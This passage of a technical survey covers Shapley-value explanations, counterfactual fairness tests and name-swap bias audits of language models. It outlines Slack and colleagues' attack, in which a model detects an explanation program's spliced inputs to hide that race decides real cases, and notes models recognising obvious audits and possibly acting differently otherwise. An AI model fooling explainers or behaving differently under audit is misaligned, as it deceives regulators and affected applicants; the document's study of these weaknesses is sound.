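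The software adds to the confusion. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Lundberg and Lee defined their values with the conditional formula, but that their general-purpose program, KernelSHAP, approximates it with the marginal one. Kumar and colleagues class TreeSHAP, a faster program for models built from decision trees, as conditional. But Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues compared TreeSHAP's results with both kinds of average in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) and found them closer to the marginal one.

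Descriptions of standard practice still differed in 2026. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes marginal averaging as the most common choice, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional averaging as the standard. Recent versions of TreeSHAP use marginal averaging by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Anyone reading a Shapley value therefore has to check which kind of averaging was used to compute it.

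### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues regard the share of 1/4 as a mistake, since changing *x*₂ cannot alter the output of *f* = *x*₁. They argue that the missing entries should keep their usual distribution, as they do in marginal averaging, because setting one entry in a file does not change the others. Conditional averaging combines the effect of an entry with the information it provides about the rest of the file.

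Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the objection into an axiom called Dummy, which requires a feature's share to be zero if changing the feature never changes the model's output. Shapley's theorem does not guarantee this. He proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of requirements, one of which is that a member who never adds anything to *v* gets nothing. In the table, knowing *x*₂ raises the conditional *v* from 1/2 to 1, so this requirement does not make its share zero. The theorem holds for both ways of averaging, so it is not a reason to prefer either.

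Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in records of 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model that could use ten features but gave non-zero weight to only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional averaging still gave non-zero shares to the other seven. They warn that such an explanation may make a model appear to use a forbidden feature when it does not.

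Conditional averages are also hard to calculate. Few patients have exactly the same blood pressure, so there may be nobody else to average over. If none of a patient's values occurs elsewhere in the data, whichever feature is added first identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Every feature then gets the same share, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would make the shares of sex and body mass index identical. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the shares then depend on how similar the values have to be.

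Another problem would remain even with unlimited data. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature changes the conditional shares of the others. In the running example, suppose the file contains *n* features that are always equal. Whichever joins first gets the whole 1/2, so each one's share is 1/(2*n*). With ten such features, *x*₁ gets 1/20, although the model and its predictions have not changed. A company that wanted a sensitive feature to look unimportant could add several others that closely track it.

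### Predictions for people who could not exist

To calculate the marginal value for *x*₂ alone, we had to run the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs. This was harmless because we knew that *f* returns its first input everywhere. We have no such guarantee for a trained model, because training only pushes it towards the right answers on inputs like those in the data.

Suppose that all we know about a model *g* is that it gets the two real inputs right, so *g*(0, 0) = 0 and *g*(1, 1) = 1. Write *a* for its output on (1, 0) and *b* for its output on (0, 1). The marginal share of *x*₂ is then

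$$\phi_2 = \frac{1 + b - a}{4}$$

*x*₂ gets nothing if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and the whole 1/2 if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. These two models make the same prediction for every real person, but their explanations contradict each other. The conditional share is 1/4 in both models.

Frye and colleagues point out that whenever real data obey a constraint such as *x*₁ = *x*₂, we can use it to remove a feature from a model's formula without changing any real person's prediction. In a similar experiment on census data, they trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people, but the marginal share of sex fell to zero. The conditional shares were similar for both networks.

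The zero may well be correct for the entry itself, if changing that entry no longer affects the new network's predictions. But almost everyone got the same prediction as before, so other features must have supplied much of the same information. It would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the network now treated men and women differently from before.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines a related method, which shuffles one feature's values among people and measures how much worse the predictions become. If a file records both sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data will include pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten features whose effects they had chosen, including two features with a correlation of 0.9. Random forests (models that average many decision trees) and neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above three other features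 with exactly the same effect, and often above one whose effect was 20 per cent larger. Linear models ranked all ten correctly. The errors therefore occurred only when correlated features were combined with a flexible model, which they say is very common.

Shapley values can go wrong in the same way. Frye and colleagues simulated data in which the outliers were cases whose first five features disagreed with the other fifteen, and trained a detector that identified them perfectly. A correct explanation should give those five features the largest shares. Marginal averaging failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The splicing caused these failures, because mixing the features of two normal cases often produces something that looks like an outlier. Conditional averaging made far fewer errors.

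A similar worry arises in finance. Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that Aas, Jullum and Løland defended conditional averaging for risk management because marginal averaging can give implausibly large shares to closely correlated features.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can exploit impossible inputs on purpose. As Kumar and colleagues and Taufiq and colleagues describe it, the attack works like this:

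1. Train a detector to tell real files from the spliced ones that an explanation program creates.
2. When the detector recognises a real file, decide the case by race.
3. When it recognises a spliced file, ignore race.

The explanation program runs the model mostly on spliced files, so it gives race no credit, even though race determines every real decision. In the two-feature example, an attacker could get the same result by choosing *a* and *b*. Defenders of marginal averaging can reply that the shares accurately describe the function, which does ignore race for most of the inputs the program tries. But the bank never decides on those inputs, and an applicant or a regulator wants to know about the decisions it does make.

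### Shares that follow causes

Both ways of averaging leave out the question of why two features go together. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, fill in the missing features by asking what they would be if someone set the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

In the running example, suppose *x*₂ causes *x*₁. Setting *x*₂ to 1 then makes *x*₁ equal to 1 too, so the model returns 1 and *x*₂ gets a share of 1/4. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂ instead, or something else causes both, setting *x*₂ has no effect on *x*₁ and the share is 0.

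| Why *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal | Marginal share of *x*₂ | Conditional share | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ causes *x*₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *x*₁ causes *x*₂ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A common cause produces both | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues also justify their method with the do-operator, but they apply it to the entry in the file, whereas Heskes and colleagues apply it to the real-world feature. Marginal shares therefore summarise counterfactuals about the model, while causal shares also depend on how the world works. Causal shares remain on the second rung of Pearl's ladder because they average over everyone's background factors instead of inferring those of the person concerned. They also explain the prediction, not the outcome.

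The loan example shows how much the choice can matter. The applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in savings and scores 200,000. Suppose the average applicant earns $95,000 and has $28,500 in savings, for an average score of 237,500. The shares must add up to the difference, −37,500. As before, each dollar of salary adds 30 cents to savings, and each extra dollar of savings goes with about $3.10 more salary.

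| | Share of salary | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −20,000 | −17,500 |
| Conditional | about −29,600 | about −7,900 |
| Causal | −35,000 | −2,500 |

In the marginal shares, the applicant's low savings count against them nearly as much as their low salary. The causal shares attribute most of the effect to the salary, because a lower salary also leads to lower savings.

Some researchers go further and count only the orders that add causes before their effects. Salary then gets −50,000 and savings get +12,500. The positive share makes sense because the applicant has saved $2,500 more than people on the same salary usually do. Heskes and colleagues give a similar example about bicycle hire on two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal averaging gives the same explanation for both predictions, although 13°C is mild for winter.

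One weakness of these ordered shares appears in an example from Heskes and colleagues, where a model returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When it returns 1, each input gets a share of 1/4. If we declare that the first input comes before the second in the causal order, even though the first has no effect on the second, the shares become 0 and 1/2. Causal shares that use every order don't change. But all causal shares need at least part of a causal diagram, and a wrong arrow can change which input gets the credit.

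### Three experiments on choosing a method

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on what the explanation is for. Marginal averaging is "true to the model" and suits people who want to know how a particular model works, while conditional averaging is "true to the data" and suits those who care more about the process that produced the data.

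They use linear models, for which the marginal share has a simple form:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here β is the feature's weight and μ is its average. Conditional shares are harder to calculate, and Chen and colleagues assume that the features are normally distributed. In one of their examples, *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, every feature has an average of 0 and the person's values are all 1. If the features are independent, the shares are 1, 2 and 3 by either method. As the correlation between *x*₂ and *x*₃ approaches 1, their conditional shares both approach 2.5.

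The mortality data cover 25,535 people from an American health survey. The model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but does not use body mass index. Marginal averaging gave body mass index no credit, while conditional averaging gave it some and reduced the other features' shares, presumably because waist size and body mass index carry much of the same information.

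Chen and colleagues suggest that giving credit to a removed sensitive feature could help detect a model that still relies on it through correlated features. They acknowledge that checking the correlations would also reveal those features. The credit can't show that the model reconstructs the removed feature, because any feature correlated with the inputs gets some credit, whether or not it had anything to do with the predictions.

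#### The loan test

Chen and colleagues tested the case in which marginal averaging should do better, using records from LendingClub, a company through which people lent money to one another. They trained a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal values are more useful to applicants who want to know what to change.

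This result follows from the algebra, whatever the data. Replacing feature *i* with its average changes the log odds by −β*ᵢ*(*xᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*), which is the marginal share with its sign reversed. Ranking features by marginal share therefore has to give the fastest fall, and Chen and colleagues come close to saying so when they explain the result.

The test also assumes that changing an applicant's circumstances would have the same effect as editing their file, which is what the applicant would need to find out. Each replacement leaves the other entries alone, so it measures only how the model responds to the edited file. An applicant can't set their age to the average. In the earlier cash-loan example, income could come top of the marginal ranking even if a pay rise would do nothing for an applicant who spends every extra dollar. The test also didn't measure whether anyone became more likely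 to repay. It is good evidence that marginal values describe the model, but not that they benefit applicants.

#### The leukaemia simulation

The other test was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients and picked 40 of the genes at random to be the causes. They simulated each patient's response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity and random noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at every point in the list.

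This is probably because a Lasso tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated genes. If it picks the wrong one, marginal averaging gives the real cause no credit. Conditional averaging spreads credit over the group, so the real cause moves up the ranking, but so do the correlated genes that have no effect.

That is useful for deciding which genes to test next, but an explanation that is true to the data doesn't identify the causes. In the running example, if *x*₁ drives the response and *x*₂ is only a side effect of *x*₁, the conditional shares are 1/4 each. They would be the same if *x*₂ were the driver.

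Conditional averaging might also do worse with data from real patients than it did in the simulation. Only the 40 genes and random noise affected the simulated response, so any other gene could be associated with it only by being correlated with one of the 40. In real patients, disease stage might affect both a gene's activity and the response to the drug. Conditional averaging could then credit a gene that has no effect on the response and isn't correlated with any gene that does.

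Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Marginal values from the Elastic Net did about as well as conditional values from the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So the advantage of conditional values in this test came from sharing credit among correlated genes, which a different model could do without conditional averaging.

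#### Whether conditional shares describe the data

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object to the slogan because conditional shares depend on the model as well as the data. If a model always returned the same number, every feature would get a share of zero, however well the features predicted the outcome.

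Frye and colleagues show that the slogan would be right if a model's predicted probabilities were exactly correct. The conditional *v*(*S*) would then equal P(*y* | *x*_S), the true probability of the outcome given the known features, and the shares would depend only on how well the features predict the outcome. To check this, they trained a model to predict from people's use of ten other drugs whether they had taken LSD. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional shares of the original model. For a less accurate model, conditional shares mix its errors with the patterns in the data. Even for a perfect model, they describe prediction, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder.

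### The view that both choices fail

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional averaging requires a second set of models to describe how the features are related, and its results depend on which redundant features are included. Marginal averaging relies on inputs the model has learned little about. Chen and colleagues answer that each method is meaningful when used for the right purpose. This is a fair reply to the charge that the methods contradict each other, since they measure different things. But it doesn't make the model's behaviour on impossible inputs any more reliable, which is still a problem for a bank that wants to be true to a flexible model.

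Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when the features are independent and the two methods agree. For example, if a model multiplies inputs that each average zero, the average prediction is zero unless every input is known, so all the inputs get equal shares. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each gets 1/2, although one is a hundred times as large as the other.

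Another example has only one feature, with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$$

The average prediction is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's share is +2. A prediction of 2 is the highest the model can give, so any change to *x* would lower it, though the person might conclude from the positive share that raising *x* further would help. A share compares a person's prediction with the average and doesn't show how the prediction would change if the feature did.

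Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to use. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that SHAP values are a bad measure.

### Attempts to combine the two

Michiels and colleagues would show people both kinds of information. They apply the model *f* = *x*₁ in two settings. In a court, *x*₁ records whether a convict has reoffended before and *x*₂ records race, and they argue that the convict should see that race got no credit. In a hospital, *x*₁ records a high heart rate and *x*₂ records obesity. Here they argue that the patient should see some credit for obesity, because losing weight might lower their heart rate and therefore their predicted risk of a heart attack.

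Their method splits each conditional share into a direct part, from changing the feature's own entry, and an indirect part, from what the feature reveals about others. In the running example, the share of 1/4 for *x*₂ has a direct part of 0 and an indirect part of 1/4, as they intended. But *x*₁ has a direct part of only 1/4, whereas its marginal share is 1/2. The direct parts alone therefore leave half of the difference unexplained. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the direct parts don't add up to the prediction.

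A correlation is also not enough to determine obesity's causal share in the hospital example. If obesity raises the heart rate, its causal share is 1/4 and the patient has reason to lose weight. If a common cause explains both, its causal share is 0, but the conditional split is the same in either case. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal shares would be more intuitive, but use conditional ones because the causes are often unknown.

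Another approach keeps marginal averaging but gives less weight to unlikely inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input before dividing credit among the features. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. In their example, two independent features follow a standard normal distribution and the model is *f* = exp(*x*₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−*x*₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the only feature the model uses gets no credit.

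Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which sets the known features as an intervention would, discards results that fall outside a chosen region of realistic inputs, and averages the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\big]$$

The region 𝒵 could be defined by a classifier trained to recognise real data. The model's behaviour outside 𝒵 doesn't affect the shares, which blocks the attack by Slack and colleagues as long as the classifier is accurate. In experiments, ManifoldShap was also much less sensitive than conditional averaging to changes in how the features were distributed.

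ManifoldShap doesn't fix the running example. The only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so if we set *x*₂ to 1 and discard (0, 1), only (1, 1) is left. The unused feature then gets 1/4, as it does with conditional averaging. ManifoldShap helps most when features are loosely related, because it can then discard the absurd combinations and keep the unusual ones. When two features always move together, no real input can separate them, so we either run the model on an input that never occurs or accept that the shares can't show which of the two the model uses.

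Work in 2026 has mostly improved one method or the other. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) objects that shuffling data can produce impossible cases, such as retired children. It counts SHAP among the methods affected and proposes three ways to keep altered inputs closer to real ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses general-purpose networks pretrained on tabular data to estimate the conditional averages. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* addresses the lack of confidence intervals in earlier methods for measuring a feature's conditional importance across a whole dataset.

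Better estimates make conditional shares more precise, but *x*₂ would still get 1/4 in the running example even if we knew every probability exactly. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the shares along with the value function they used. It would help a refused applicant to be told in words whether a share for savings describes the entry in the file, what savings indicate about the applicant's salary, or what would happen if the applicant really saved more.

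## Flipping a protected attribute and counterfactual fairness

A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may ask whether it would have approved her had she been a man. Sex and race are protected attributes, which are characteristics covered by anti-discrimination law. Like the earlier question about income, hers has two readings. She may be asking what the model would output if only the entry for sex in her file were changed, which the bank can find out by running the model again. Or she may be asking what would have happened had she lived as a man, in which case the bank might also have seen different jobs, pay and savings. The second reading assumes that we can set a person's sex in a causal model, which some philosophers dispute.

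Retyping the entry is an attribute flip. If *x* stands for a person's other entries and *a* for their group, a model passes when

$$f(x, a) = f(x, a')$$

for every other group *a*′. The flip is a counterfactual about the model, so anyone who can run the model can check it.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test based on the other reading. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every other group,

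$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here Ŷ with the subscript *a*′ is the prediction this person would have received as a member of group *a*′, computed using Pearl's three steps. When the features reveal the person's background factors exactly, the condition is simply that the model must give the person and their "counterfactual twin" in the other group the same prediction (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020, *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*).

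### The red car

Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In the simplest version,

$$X = A + U$$

where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, U is aggressiveness, and X records how red the car is. A driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3. Had this driver belonged to the other group, X would have been 2.

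| Predictor | Actual prediction | After the attribute flip | After the structural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The predictor X passes the flip test because group membership isn't one of its inputs, but it isn't counterfactually fair, since it penalizes the driver for a taste that comes with the group. The predictor X − A is counterfactually fair because it uses A only to remove the group's influence on the car, which leaves U, but it fails the flip test.

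No sensible predictor passes both tests here. A predictor that passes the flip test can depend only on X, and any score that rises with X will be higher for this driver than for their twin. Comparing real drivers who own the same car can also mislead. A driver from the other group with X = 3 has U = 3, so X − A scores them higher than this driver. The difference looks like discrimination but reflects more aggressive driving.

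Ordinary training can produce either kind of predictor. Suppose accidents depend only on U, drivers are split evenly between the two groups, and U has a standard deviation of 1. A linear model fitted to both X and A will be X − A. If the insurer deletes A to make the model fair, it makes the model unfair instead, because the best linear model becomes 0.8X plus a constant, which gives every member of group 1 a score 0.8 higher than their twin's.

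Including the entry doesn't always make a model counterfactually fair, though. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live, and police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most. A model fitted to race and neighbourhood would reproduce the effects of that policing, so it would not be counterfactually fair.

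### Routes from group to decision

Counterfactual fairness, as defined so far, rules out every effect of group membership on the prediction, which can be too strict. Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women were rejected more often than men. In their simplified diagram, sex affects admission only through the course people apply for, and women tend to choose courses that reject more applicants. Kusner and colleagues judge this effect acceptable if the choice of course was the applicants' own. A direct effect of sex on admission, among people applying for the same course, would still be discrimination.

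Path-specific fairness allows for such judgements. We decide which routes from group to decision are unfair and write W for the features that lie on none of them. We then change the group but hold W at its actual value *w*:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a,\,w} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a',\,w} = y \mid x, a)$$

Suppose that members of group 1 also drive further each year. Let mileage be M = 2A + V, where V is another background factor, and let the insurer's score be X + M. If our driver has V = 1, then M is 3 and the score is 6.

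| Routes that count as unfair | Score had the driver been in the other group |
|---|---|
| Only direct use of the group entry | 6 |
| Direct use, and the route through the car | 5 |
| All routes | 3 |

The top row is the attribute flip, which holds every other feature fixed, and the bottom row is the original form of counterfactual fairness, which holds nothing fixed. These tests are the two ends of a range, and choosing between them means deciding which effects of group membership a decision-maker may take into account.

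A causal diagram cannot settle whether it is fair for a protected attribute to affect a decision through a particular variable. An insurer might say that charging for mileage is fair because driving further exposes drivers to more accidents, and a driver might answer that segregated housing put them a long way from work. Treating women's choice of course as a fair influence on Berkeley admissions is open to the same objection, since upbringing and expectations may have shaped that choice.

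### Law students' grades

Kusner and colleagues applied their definition to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected every other feature in the data, which ruled out the safest approach of using only unaffected features. They therefore built two fair predictors on stronger assumptions. One infers a hidden variable, "knowledge", which affects all the grades and scores but doesn't depend on race or sex. The other subtracts the part of each student's earlier grades and LSAT score that race and sex predict, and uses the remainder, much as X − A does.

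| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| What race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Counterfactual fairness therefore made the typical error about 5 or 6 per cent larger. Kusner and colleagues also used the knowledge equations to simulate the students with a different race or sex. Changing race still shifted the predictions of the model that left out race and sex, though less than those of the model with all features. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, because sex had almost no effect on earlier grades or LSAT scores in the fitted equations.

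The simulation assumes the equations are right and computes what would follow from them, so it can't show that they are right. The errors are also hard to interpret, because Kusner and colleagues think the first-year grades are biased, so a fair predictor should not match them perfectly.

The problem is harder when the bias lies in the world rather than in the records. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against their ethnic group. A counterfactually fair score ignores this prejudice, but the business is still more likely to fail, and the owner would be left with the debt. Silva, who helped devise the criterion, suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could share the risk. That seems better than refusing the loan, but a lender cannot arrange it by adjusting its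 model.

### Matching people instead of writing equations

Most auditors have no causal equations they trust. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) offer a method that needs none. To test a hiring model, they pair each woman with a man so that the total difference within the pairs is as small as possible and the paired men have the same spread of features as men in general. They then count the pairs in which the model gives the two people different decisions. In practice, a neural network approximates the pairing by generating a counterpart for each woman.

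In the red-car example, this gives the structural answer. Every score in group 1 is one unit higher than it would otherwise be, so the driver with X = 3 is matched to a counterpart with X = 2. The match is right because people keep their rank when they change groups and because both groups are equally aggressive. If group 1 contained more aggressive drivers for an unrelated reason, the matching would count that difference as an effect of the group too.

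Black and colleagues compared their matching method with Kusner and colleagues' equations on the law school data, using a model that predicted whether students would finish in the top half of their class. According to the equations, the model placed 811 black students in the bottom half whom it would have placed in the top half had they been white. Matching found 835. Neither method found anyone who would have moved the other way. The totals are close, but the two methods didn't identify all the same students, since matching tended to pick out those with higher grades and LSAT scores. Their agreement also doesn't show that either method is right about any particular student.

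Matching can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in overall rates. In simulated data on 10,000 men and 10,000 women, a model trained to equalise hiring rates hired 27 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Yet it rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. It kept the rates similar by rewarding long hair, which helped long-haired applicants of both sexes and harmed experienced women with short hair.

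In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) use matching to test whether explanations of a lending model's decisions differ between groups. They object to flipping the protected attribute because changing race but not postcode, for example, may describe someone who hardly ever occurs in the data. Instead, they match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances and the same repayment record. They then use a method related to Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features, and compare the two explanations.

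On a German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, 68 to 92 per cent of people got the same decision as their match but a different explanation, depending on which of six standard training methods produced the model. Popoola and Sheppard call this hidden bias. When they trained a model to keep the explanations similar, the figure fell to 17 per cent. On American mortgage data, it fell from about half to 1 per cent. The German model became somewhat worse at ranking applicants by risk, scoring 0.69 instead of 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5.

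Much of this may come from differences between the matched people rather than bias. In the earlier loan example, the bank adds salary to five times savings. An applicant with a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000 scores 225,000, and so does one with $75,000 and $30,000. Compared with the average applicant, the shares of salary and savings are −10,000 and −2,500 for the first applicant, and −20,000 and +7,500 for the second. On Popoola and Sheppard's scale from 0 to 1, these explanations differ by about 0.3, although the bank used the same rule for both people and doesn't know their sex. Standard models scored about 0.36 to 0.40 on the mortgage data. Popoola and Sheppard accept that differences between the matched people can add to the score, but those differences make it hard to read their percentages as rates of discrimination.

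### Whether counterfactual fairness is just equal rates

Demographic parity requires a model to give each prediction at the same rate in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid A = 1)$$

Demographic parity belongs on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, since anyone can check it from records of predictions and group membership. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds almost nothing to it. If they are right, people can test for counterfactual fairness without the equations of a causal model.

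The simple half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair prediction depends on the background factors and not on the group. If those factors are distributed the same way in every group, the predictions are too, so demographic parity holds. Silva agrees that this works in the simplest case. It can fail if group and background factors are related. If aggressive drivers are more common in group 1 for an unrelated reason, X − A is still counterfactually fair but gives group 1 higher scores on average. A prediction can also satisfy path-specific fairness without demographic parity, as the Berkeley example shows.

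For the other half, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output the background factor. Changing someone's group doesn't change their background factors, so the prediction stays the same and the predictor counts as counterfactually fair. Silva objects that the output doesn't become a background factor just because they call it one. What would have happened to a person depends on how the world works, and the predictor's output may have nothing to do with that.

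We can see the problem by giving the red-car equations the same change of sign as in the earlier example of the training course. Suppose U has a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and

$$X = U \;\text{ if } A = 0, \qquad X = 1 - U \;\text{ if } A = 1$$

where U now stands for whatever lies behind people's choice of car. Records of groups and cars look exactly as they did under X = A + U. The predictor X − A still has the same spread of scores in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. But our driver with A = 1 and X = 3 now has a U of −2. In the other group, they would have had X = −2, and their score would have been −2 instead of 2.

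Silva's own counterexample is more general. It allows any correlation between the features a person would have in one group and those the same person would have in the other. Demographic parity holds in every case, but counterfactual fairness depends on that correlation, which no experiment can measure. Silva concludes that demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as a background factor that adds the same amount in either group.

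The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start with only a predictor and may choose a causal model to go with it. They have shown that for any predictor with equal rates, there is a causal model in which it is fair. Silva is right about the applicant's question, which is whether the predictor is fair in the world they live in.

Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods beat the three from the original paper on fairness, accuracy and speed. One of the simple methods rescales scores so that each group has the same mean and spread, which keeps everyone's rank within their group. This is useful if the aim is equal rates. The comparison with the original methods is less convincing, because their version of the safest one used every feature except the protected ones, whereas Kusner and colleagues allow only features that group membership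 doesn't affect.

Even if a model passes all these tests, refused applicants in one group may need larger changes to be approved. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues describe two groups whose incomes are centred on the cut-off for a credit card, with one group's incomes spread twice as widely as the other's. The approval rates are equal. The model doesn't use the group entry, and if each person's income is the same background factor multiplied by 1 or 2 according to group, changing a person's group wouldn't change their decision. But refused members of the group with the wider spread need, on average, a pay rise twice as large.

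### Swapping names on applications

A language model that reads job applications may have no entry for race to flip, but researchers can add one. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the prompt states a mortgage applicant's race, and the researchers compare the interest rates that models recommend when only the stated race changes. More often, auditors change the applicant's name. This design comes from Bertrand and Mullainathan, who in 2004 reported sending fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

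*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on the same 24,024 pairs of applications for about 6,000 real job postings. The two applications in each pair differed only in the name, and each model decided whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among major American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

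Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one model in the comparison predates 2024.

The small average gaps hide many individual changes. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave the two names different decisions in about 15 per cent of the pairs. The figures imply that roughly 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Kusner and colleagues rejected tests based on average effects because a model could harm half of a group and favour the other half without showing any gap. However, some of the reversals may have nothing to do with race. Gao and colleagues didn't compare two names of the same race and sex, so we can't tell how often changing the name alone would have altered the answer.

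Other audits have found no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same income, credit score and loan. The model approved applicants with Black and White names at similar rates and was about equally confident in both sets of decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

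Vohra and Ravikiran's method detected biases they had deliberately planted, so a failure of measurement doesn't fully explain the result. But their requests covered three subjects and five models, which probably made gaps of a point or less hard to detect. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and may behave differently when they don't recognise one. When candidates appeared side by side, the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect in the study.

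The direction of the results also varies. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with White names, although the effect for Black names was not significant in any single model. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names and another in which hiring emails favoured White names over Hispanic ones.

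Part of the explanation may be that a name is not the same thing as a race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. The prompts signalled that a user was Black or White by a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White users identified by the same kind of signal, but only 0.66 between users of the same race identified by different kinds. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the signal. An audit that uses only names therefore can't establish how a model treats Black users in general.

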